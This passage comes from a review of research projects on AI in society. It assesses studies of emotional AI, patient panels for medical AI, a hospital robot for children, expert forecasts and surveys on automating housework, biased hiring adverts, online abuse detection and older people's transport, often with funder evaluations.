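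The team then used the focus groups to write questions for a survey of 2,068 UK adults, which the polling company ICM ran in the summer of 2022. The questions covered ten uses of emotional AI and included positive as well as negative statements. Large majorities were concerned about manipulation through social media and through toys. The sample was nationally representative, so the survey is much better evidence of public opinion than the focus groups.

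Bakir and colleagues conclude that nobody yet knows how well emotion profiling can manipulate people, and that there is even less research on systems that read faces and bodies. They describe experiments during the 2020 US election in which other researchers, working with Meta, changed what people saw on its platforms for three months. The changes had large effects on what users did online but no measurable effect on their political attitudes. However, three months near the end of a campaign may be too short to change anyone's mind, and the experiments could not show how whole societies respond.

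#### JST's verdict and the project's influence

JST's *Research and Development Project Post-Evaluation Report* (2024) gave the Japanese half of the project a mixed assessment. The evaluators praised its 28 academic papers and 22 conference reports and called the project satisfactory overall, but they found that the analysis was "somewhat superficial" and offered few new discoveries. They had hoped to learn whether people in Japan and Britain differ in how readily they accept emotional AI, whether culture or the algorithms explain any difference, and what rules should follow, but the project did not answer these questions. They found the design-fiction workshops interesting but wanted more detail about the results.

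They complained that the team had not defined emotional AI clearly and had said little about the differences between technologies. Those differences matter because the doubts about reading faces do not apply equally to every technology. Writing "I'm furious" gives a computer much better evidence of anger than frowning does. Bakir and colleagues distinguish sensors that measure the body from systems that draw conclusions from text and online behaviour, but they use a single term for both, which makes it easy to assume that objections to one apply to the other.

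The British researchers may have had more effect on regulators. The UK has no law specifically about emotion recognition, but its data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, has warned against high-risk uses because of inaccuracy, bias and discrimination. According to Bakir and colleagues, the regulator drew on work by McStay's Emotional AI Lab about uses that data protection law may not cover. One such use would be an advertising screen that reads the faces of passers-by without identifying them. McStay is among those making this claim about the lab's influence, and the lab was already working with Mantello before the grant began, so it is unclear how much credit the project deserves.

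The European Union has gone further by banning emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. The European Parliament voted for the ban in June 2023, and it was kept in the final AI Act and took effect in February 2025. Bakir and colleagues treat the EU's rules as the context for their research, not as a result of it.

### Patients and medical AI

Jane Kaye, who directs Oxford's Centre for Health, Law and Emerging Technologies, and Beverley Yamamoto of Osaka University wanted to create an "engagement platform". This would be a lasting arrangement for patients, the public, health workers and developers to discuss medical AI and influence how hospitals use it. Surveys can record people's worries about a technology, but they do not let people act on them. Kaye and Yamamoto focused on the university hospitals in their two cities.

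The AIDE Project's researchers held focus groups with members of the public and interviewed health professionals and specialists in AI or policy, according to the project's website. Some of the health professionals had never used AI. Their views matter because a doctor who follows bad advice from an AI system may be held responsible. *Perspectives on the use of artificial intelligence in Japan* (2026) explains that, according to Japan's health ministry, practitioners remain responsible for diagnosis and treatment even when they use AI.

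Each national team also had a panel of patients and members of the public who advised it throughout the project. This was more unusual in Japan, where such panels are less developed. The Osaka team accepted volunteers in the order they applied, and the resulting members, who included representatives of patients' groups, were keen enough to study medical AI on their own initiative. JST called this fortunate. *Perspectives on artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Katirai, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2023) reports a two-part workshop that explored the panel's views. Enthusiasts are probably the best suited to several years of unpaid or poorly paid meetings, but they are unlikely to represent patients who distrust medical AI or have never thought about it. The panel's views are therefore more useful for finding problems than for measuring public opinion.

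The team also studied people's values using Q-sort, a method in which each participant ranks dozens of values and researchers look for groups of people with similar rankings. They found two types, one cautious and one eager. JST thought this too crude to be of much use, and it is hard to see how a hospital would treat the two types differently. The evaluators wished the team had found out exactly what made patients anxious and which explanations reassured them. But a good explanation can reassure people even when the system is bad, so it would be at least as useful to know whether patients' objections led anyone to change a system.

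JST mentions no such case. The AIDE Project's *Advocating for the value of patient and public engagement in AI* records that Yamamoto and her colleague Kazuto Kato gave a short presentation about the panel's role to the committee for Osaka University's AI Hospital project. This seems to be the closest the panel came to hospital decisions. Presenting to a committee is a start, but it does not give patients a say in which systems the hospital buys.

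The most practical product was "AI Healthcare Discussion Cards for Everyone", a set of cards that the Osaka team developed to bring the views of patients and the public into medicine that uses AI. The two national teams also wrote about their conclusions together. In *Moving beyond Technical Issues to Stakeholder Involvement*, Kaye, Shah and colleagues (2024) discuss what developers should consider if they want people to trust AI in healthcare.

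JST praised the panel and called the platform an excellent model for the rest of HITE, but judged that the project had achieved only "a certain level" of results against its goals. The pandemic delayed the work by about a year, and the British team did not carry out one of its planned research packages. The project team acknowledged in its final report that the comparison between the countries, and the platform design that depended on it, fell short.

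It is unclear whether the platform lasted. In May 2024 JST expected its activities to continue and hoped other hospitals would copy it, but they would need a guide to recruiting and running a panel. The University of Oxford's *AIDE Project* describes the British project as finished. Its last public activities there included three online events in May and June 2023, which remain available as podcasts.

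### A robot for children in hospital

Mary Ellen Foster, a computer scientist at Glasgow, and Samina Ali, a paediatrician at the University of Alberta, led the project that came closest to measuring trustworthiness. Their robot, a small humanoid called NAO that can talk, gesture and dance, is meant to distract and comfort children while a nurse puts a needle into a vein.

Earlier hospital robots mostly followed a script or had a hidden operator, but this one chooses its own actions. Foster, Stinson and colleagues (2025) describe how in detail in *Bringing a socially assistive robot to the paediatric emergency department*. A camera films the child's face, and software estimates where the child is looking and which of six emotions the expression matches. This is emotional AI, with all the problems of reading faces, and in a hospital the child may also be wearing a mask or be hidden behind a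 nurse. The software therefore gives its estimates a confidence score between 0 and 1 and uses a threshold to decide which are reliable enough. A research assistant with a tablet confirms or overrules the estimates.

A planning program then decides what the robot should do. The researchers describe the situation as ⟨F, I, G, A⟩: facts that can be true or false, the initial state, the goal and the available actions. Each action has conditions that must hold before the robot can take it, and one or more possible outcomes. The planner cannot choose the outcome, so it prepares a branch for each one.

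For example, the robot may check a child's anxiety after the nurse has explained the procedure. If anxiety is normal, the robot carries on and might practise breathing exercises with the child. If anxiety is high, it might dance as a distraction, lead a calming exercise and then check again. If the child is very anxious and no longer paying attention, it stops, because another voice could make things worse.

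A person makes the final judgment about how the child feels, and the software selects the robot's response. This seems a sensible way to use unreliable emotion recognition, since someone in the room can correct a mistake before the robot jokes with a crying child. But the hospital needs a trained operator for each session, which could make the robot expensive to use.

#### Testing the robot

The team designed the robot with emergency staff, who insisted that it never talk over them and that they be able to stop it at once. The team then tried it with 25 children aged 5 to 11 in two Canadian hospitals between October 2023 and July 2024. In the first round the robot sometimes danced without music, repeated songs or got ahead of the nurse. More seriously, given what the staff had asked for, it occasionally failed to stop when told to. The operators noticed fewer glitches in the second round,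 and the team decided that the robot was ready for a clinical trial.

Children and parents liked the robot, and some parents said it relieved them of the pressure to distract their child. Foster and colleagues found that some parents who trusted the medical staff trusted the robot almost automatically. This is understandable, because parents expect a hospital to check its equipment, but it means a hospital cannot treat their trust as evidence that the robot works.

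The trial compares pain and distress in children who have the robot and children who receive standard care. The planned total is 90 children aged 5 to 11 at two sites, according to Find Trial's *Using a robot to help children cope with pain during medical procedures*. The trial was still under way when Foster and colleagues published their account in October 2025, and the team has not published a result.

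Foster and colleagues cite an earlier review of ten trials with 815 children, in which robots reduced anxiety and attempts to avoid the needle but had no statistically significant effect on pain or fear. Ali had also led a trial of a simpler robot with 86 children, reported in *A randomized trial of robot-based distraction to reduce children’s distress and pain* (Ali, Manaloor and colleagues, 2021). The robot modestly reduced distress but did not reduce pain. Yet 95 per cent of parents in the robot group were very satisfied with how staff had managed their child's pain, compared with 72 per cent of the other parents.

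The new trial compares the robot with standard care, so even a good result would not show whether the AI was responsible. The improvement could come from having any friendly robot in the room. To find out whether reading the child's mood and planning around it helps, the researchers would need a third group of children with a robot that only followed a script.

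## Social impact: housework, hiring, online abuse and transport

The effects of AI on daily life are hard to test because many of the machines involved are rare or do not exist yet. Ekaterina Hertog of Oxford and Nobuko Nagase of Ochanomizu University, who led a project in the UK–Japan call, therefore asked experts to forecast how much housework and care work could be automated, and asked the public whether they would want this. Three projects in the Canada–UK initiative also dealt with daily life. Two worked on remedies for online abuse and bias in hiring, and the third modelled older people's demand for self-driving transport.

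### How much housework could machines do?

In 2013 the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne predicted that 47 per cent of American employment was at risk from automation. Their prediction set off a long debate, almost entirely about paid work. Lehdonvirta, Shi and colleagues (2023) point out in *The future(s) of unpaid work* that working-age people in the UK spend about 43 per cent of their work and study time on unpaid domestic work, and that women do most of it.

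Hertog and Nagase's team also criticised Frey and Osborne's method, in which machine learning researchers judged whether 70 occupations could be automated and an algorithm extended their judgments to 632 others. The team argued that this treated the opinions of one kind of expert as fact. They wanted to use a more varied panel and see whether experts' backgrounds affected their forecasts.

The team used the Delphi method, in which experts make forecasts separately, see a summary of one another's answers and then revise their own. Anonymity lets them learn from each other without deferring to the most senior person. The 65 experts, 36 in Japan and 29 in the UK, came from universities, corporate research and business, and 29 of the 65 were women. For each of 17 domestic tasks, they estimated what percentage of the time people now spend on it could be automated in five and ten years. The researchers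 asked those with the highest and lowest estimates to explain their answers, and showed the explanations to everyone. Fifty-seven experts then changed at least one answer, and the estimates moved somewhat closer together.

On average, the experts thought that 39 per cent of the time spent on a task could be automated within ten years. The average was 44 per cent for housework and 28 per cent for care.

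| Task | Automatable in 5 years | Automatable in 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Grocery shopping | 45% | 59% |
| Using services, such as banks | 37% | 52% |
| Dish washing | 33% | 47% |
| Household cleaning | 34% | 46% |
| Cooking | 32% | 46% |
| Teaching a child | 27% | 40% |
| Caring for an adult | 24% | 35% |
| Physical childcare | 12% | 21% |

Grocery shopping came top partly because of how the researchers defined automation. *The Future of AI Technology and Housework* (Nagase, Lehdonvirta and colleagues, 2024) reproduces the instructions, under which any time saved by shopping online counted as automation. Hiring someone through an app could count too, if the app used AI. Much of the forecast therefore does not require robots. The 39 per cent is a simple average of the 17 tasks, so mending clothes counts as much as cooking, which takes most people far more time.

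The low figure for childcare also reflects more than the experts' views of the technology. The researchers had told them to ignore whether people would want a task automated, but most of the explanations for low care estimates were about social acceptance, privacy or the effects on children's development. One expert objected that companies develop what they expect people to buy, so technical feasibility cannot be separated from demand. The objection is reasonable, but it means the figures don't show how much childcare the experts thought machines would be able to do.

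#### Why Japanese men expected less

British experts predicted that 42 per cent of domestic work could be automated in ten years, while Japanese experts predicted 36 per cent. The difference was mostly between men. British men predicted 46 per cent and Japanese men 35 per cent, while women in both countries predicted about 38 per cent. Lehdonvirta and colleagues also describe the ten-year gap between the countries as 33 per cent, but that figure matches their five-year averages of 32 and 24 per cent.

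Nagase and colleagues found that Japanese men's five-year forecasts were significantly lower than British men's for 12 of the 17 tasks. Japanese men who worked as engineers in companies were especially pessimistic, even after the researchers accounted for age and other characteristics. The team suspects that these men know and care little about housework because they do little of it. On an average day, 15 per cent of Japanese men aged 20 to 59 cook, compared with 54 per cent of British men. If the engineers who could build household machines see no need for them, their pessimism could help keep those machines from being built.

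That would matter in a country with as many old people as Japan, but the evidence is limited. The panel included only six male company engineers from Japan and five from the UK, and the Japanese team found its experts mainly through its own contacts. The engineers may also have been right. Nagase and colleagues mention the state of Japanese research on smart technology as another possible reason, and an engineer who works on a product every day may know its limits better than a professor or investor does.

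### Who would use the machines?

Even if a machine could do the cooking, people might not let it. The team could not judge people's willingness by observing families, because Japanese wives nearly always earn less than their husbands and work shorter hours. A wife might do all the cooking because the couple think she should, or because the family loses less income when she spends time on it than when her husband does.

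To separate these explanations, the researchers used vignette surveys, which describe imaginary situations and vary the details. A respondent might read that they earn 3,000 yen an hour and their spouse 750, and that a cooking robot costs 250 yen for half an hour and saves 25 minutes of work. They could choose the robot, paid help or their spouse, or do all the cooking themselves. The project ran separate surveys on cooking, cleaning, childcare and care for older people, with about 5,000 respondents each, according to Nagase's final report to JST, *AI 等テクノロジーと世帯における無償労働の未来* (roughly, "AI and other technologies and the future of unpaid work in households").

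In the cleaning survey, both men and women were more likely to choose the robot when they or their spouse earned more or worked longer hours, when the robot was cheap and effective, and when paid help was expensive. Well-paid women were no more inclined than well-paid men to do the cleaning themselves. Nagase concludes that Japanese women do most of the housework mainly because of the gaps in pay and working hours rather than beliefs about women's role.

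This is encouraging if true, since governments can change pay and hours more easily than beliefs. But people may be more even-handed when answering a survey than when sharing housework at home. Beliefs about women's role may also contribute to the pay gap.

The type of work also mattered. When a woman's hypothetical wage rose, she became much more likely to use a machine for cooking or cleaning. She was more inclined to turn to her husband for childcare and to a paid carer for looking after an older relative.

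#### Is price the main obstacle?

Three members of the Japanese team, Omori, Nagase and Usui (2026), later analysed the cooking survey in more detail in *Preferences for Domestic AI and Robots in Japan*, using 14,853 choices by 4,951 married people. Being the cheapest way to get the cooking done raised the robot's chance of being chosen by only 15 percentage points, although people who cared only about cost would always have chosen it in that case. Together, all the details that the researchers varied, including prices, wages, working hours and children, explained less than 7 per cent of the variation in whether people chose the robot.

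Omori and colleagues then simulated a subsidy that paid two-thirds of the robot's price. In one version, where the robot cost 185 yen per half hour, only about 2 per cent of people started using it because of the subsidy. Between a fifth and a quarter would have used it anyway, and roughly three-quarters refused it either way. They conclude that government subsidies alone cannot bring robots into people's kitchens.

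However, the robot in this simulation was already cheap for the time it saved, even without the subsidy. It saved about ten minutes of work in each half hour, so saving half an hour of cooking cost about 570 yen, less than the 700 to 900 yen at which the simulation valued half an hour of a husband's or wife's time. The result is therefore weak evidence about subsidising a robot that costs as much as a car. It is better evidence that many people would refuse even a cheap robot.

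Their reasons are less clear. Omori and colleagues point to safety, reliability and privacy, but the scenarios did not vary any of these. Some people may simply enjoy cooking or doubt that the food would be good. One of the model's stranger results is that the median man behaves as if the robot cost almost two million times its actual price. This is better read as a sign that he will not use it than as a measure of how strongly he objects.

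#### Comparing Britain and Japan

The team also asked people in both countries whether they would use the technology that the experts had forecast. The Japanese survey had about 25,000 respondents. Nagase had expected more resistance in Japan, where mothers do more of the housework, but British women were the most reluctant to use machines to save time on childcare. Young people were keener than older people in both countries. The age gap was larger in Britain, where older people were less willing than those in Japan. Nagase tentatively suggests that norms weaken quickly when they burden a few people heavily. For example, Japanese families moved away from looking after older relatives themselves within about twenty years.

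The British vignette survey is hard to compare with the Japanese ones because it did not begin until 2023 and covered twelve tasks at once. According to an abstract on the University of Surrey's website, the team sent it to 12,000 people. In the preliminary results, respondents with partners were more open to automating housework than care. Single people were equally open to both, but wanted to look after their pets themselves.

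Older people who are cared for by a machine may not be the ones who choose it. Hertog, Ruppanner and Churchill (2024), in *Silicon caregivers*, analysed a 2017 survey of 13,839 working-age adults in 28 European countries about being looked after by a robot in old age. Men were more comfortable with the idea than women, and professionals and managers were more comfortable than people in other jobs. Women do more of the caring, so they have more to gain from a machine that does it for them, but this does not seem to make them want to be cared for by one.

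#### What the saved time could be worth

The project also estimated the economic effects of automation. In *The future of unpaid work*, Hertog, Fukuda and colleagues (2023) started from Frey and Osborne's figures for similar paid jobs. According to Nagase's report, the model assumed, for example, that if cooks had a 30 per cent chance of losing their jobs to machines, families would spend 30 per cent less time cooking. If people then used the time saved for paid work, women's full-time employment rate could rise by 2 per cent in Japan and 0.7 per cent in the UK, and their part-time rate by 6 per cent in Japan and 4 per cent in the UK.

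These are best treated as upper limits. The chance that a job disappears is not the same as the share of a task that a machine can do, and people with more free time may prefer to rest. Nagase's report cites a Japanese study which found that men whose paid hours fell took more leisure and did no more housework.

A later simulation used the project's own data and accounted for how many people said they would use the technology. The predicted saving was only 14 per cent of unpaid work in Japan and 13 per cent in the UK. This would still cover most of the shortage of unpaid work that the team expects by 2060 as the population ages, except in Japanese childcare.

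#### JST's verdict

JST gave the project its usual overall rating, "sufficient results", but praised it more than most of the others. The evaluators called the research original and the data internationally valuable, and noted that the forecast had received a lot of attention, including from the BBC. They also thought the project had shown that a person's earning power and the relative prices of machines and human labour determine whether housework is automated. Omori and colleagues' later analysis suggests that this is at most partly true, since most people in their simulation refused a robot that was the cheapest option.

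JST's main objection was that the project took married couples with children, or with a relative to care for, as its model households. Such households are no longer typical in Japan, where more and more people live alone or never marry. The team did survey unmarried people about cooking and cleaning, but much of the project was about how couples divide the work, and a person who lives alone cannot share it with a spouse. An older person living alone may also need a machine more than any of the couples do.

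### The forecast five years on

The experts gave their final answers in June 2021, so the period covered by their five-year forecast, an average of 27 per cent, has now passed. Robots have not taken over a quarter of the housework. In June 2026 Omori and colleagues still described domestic robots as a new technology not yet in wide use. Robot vacuum cleaners are the most common kind, but YouGov's *In Britain's smart homes, a few devices dominate the market* reports that fewer than one in ten Britons in every age group own a smart vacuum cleaner.

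This does not prove the experts wrong, because they were forecasting what technology could do, not what people would buy. They were instructed to include automation that existed but had not spread, for example because of its cost. Their definition of automation was so broad that it is hard to say what would have proved the forecast wrong. It would have been better to ask them how many minutes a day people would spend on each task in 2026, because their answers could be checked against a time-use survey.

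Owning a machine does not always save time either. A study of British households, *Impacts of Digitalised Daily Life on Climate Change, 2023-2024*, found that automation reduced manual cleaning in some homes but led others to clean more often. Nagase and colleagues cite research which found that housewives' daily housework in Japan grew by 20 to 30 minutes between 1976 and 1991, while electrical appliances were spreading. If people respond to a better machine by wanting a cleaner house, forecasts of free time based only on what machines can do will be too high, even if they are right about the machines.

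### Bias in hiring

The BIAS project, led by Monideepa Tarafdar of Lancaster and Linglong Kong of Alberta, dealt with automated hiring, which employers already use. Gender and ethnic bias can enter at several points. The wording of an advertisement may put some people off, the software that places it online may show it mostly to men, and a program that ranks applicants may learn bias from an employer's past decisions. In 2018 Reuters reported that Amazon had abandoned an experimental recruiting tool that marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". The tool had been trained on CVs that came mostly from men.

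Wording is the easiest of these to change, but deleting words such as "he" is not enough. Many people associate ambition with men and considerateness with women, and an employer may have good reason to ask for either quality. In 2022 members of the team published an algorithm that scores an advertisement for gender bias and suggests alternative wording close to the original, which is more useful to an employer than a warning that the text is biased. The score measures only the wording. To find out whether more women apply, an employer would have to publish both versions and compare the applicants. A neutral advertisement would also not help women whom the ranking software later rejected.

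### Detecting online abuse

Kalina Bontcheva of Sheffield and Wendy Chun of Simon Fraser University led a project on detecting and countering abusive language online. Detection software usually learns from posts that people have labelled as abusive or harmless, so it also learns their differing opinions about what counts as abuse. Members of a minority may use a slur among themselves as a sign of friendship, and a victim may quote an insult in order to report it. A program that relies on the words alone could block posts by the people it is supposed to protect.

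A detector that seems accurate can also flag more harmless posts than abusive ones, because most posts are harmless. Suppose 100 posts in 10,000 are abusive, and a detector catches 90 of them but also flags 5 per cent of the harmless ones. It will flag 495 harmless posts, which is about 85 per cent of all the posts it flags. A platform can set the detector to flag fewer posts, but it will then miss more abuse.

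Abuse detectors also go out of date. In 2023 Bontcheva and her Sheffield colleagues reported that models trained on older posts did significantly worse on newer ones, as topics, language and social norms changed. Platforms therefore need people to keep labelling new posts and debating what counts as abuse.

### Transport for older people

Ed Manley of Leeds and Babak Mehran of Manitoba led Responsible Automation for Inclusive Mobility, which was about older people's demand for autonomous transport. Self-driving cars could help people who have had to give up driving. The liability project was about who should be responsible when these cars have accidents.

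Forecasting this demand is difficult because records of past journeys leave out the ones that people wanted to make but could not. The data do not distinguish someone who stopped visiting a friend after losing their licence from someone who does not want to travel. A model based only on those records would send vehicles to places where older people already get around easily. Asking people what they would use avoids this problem, but few of them have tried the service, which is also a weakness of asking about cooking robots. Their answers may also depend on whether they need help besides driving. A taxi driver can carry a passenger's shopping or steady them on the steps, and a driverless car may be of little use to someone who cannot reach it alone.
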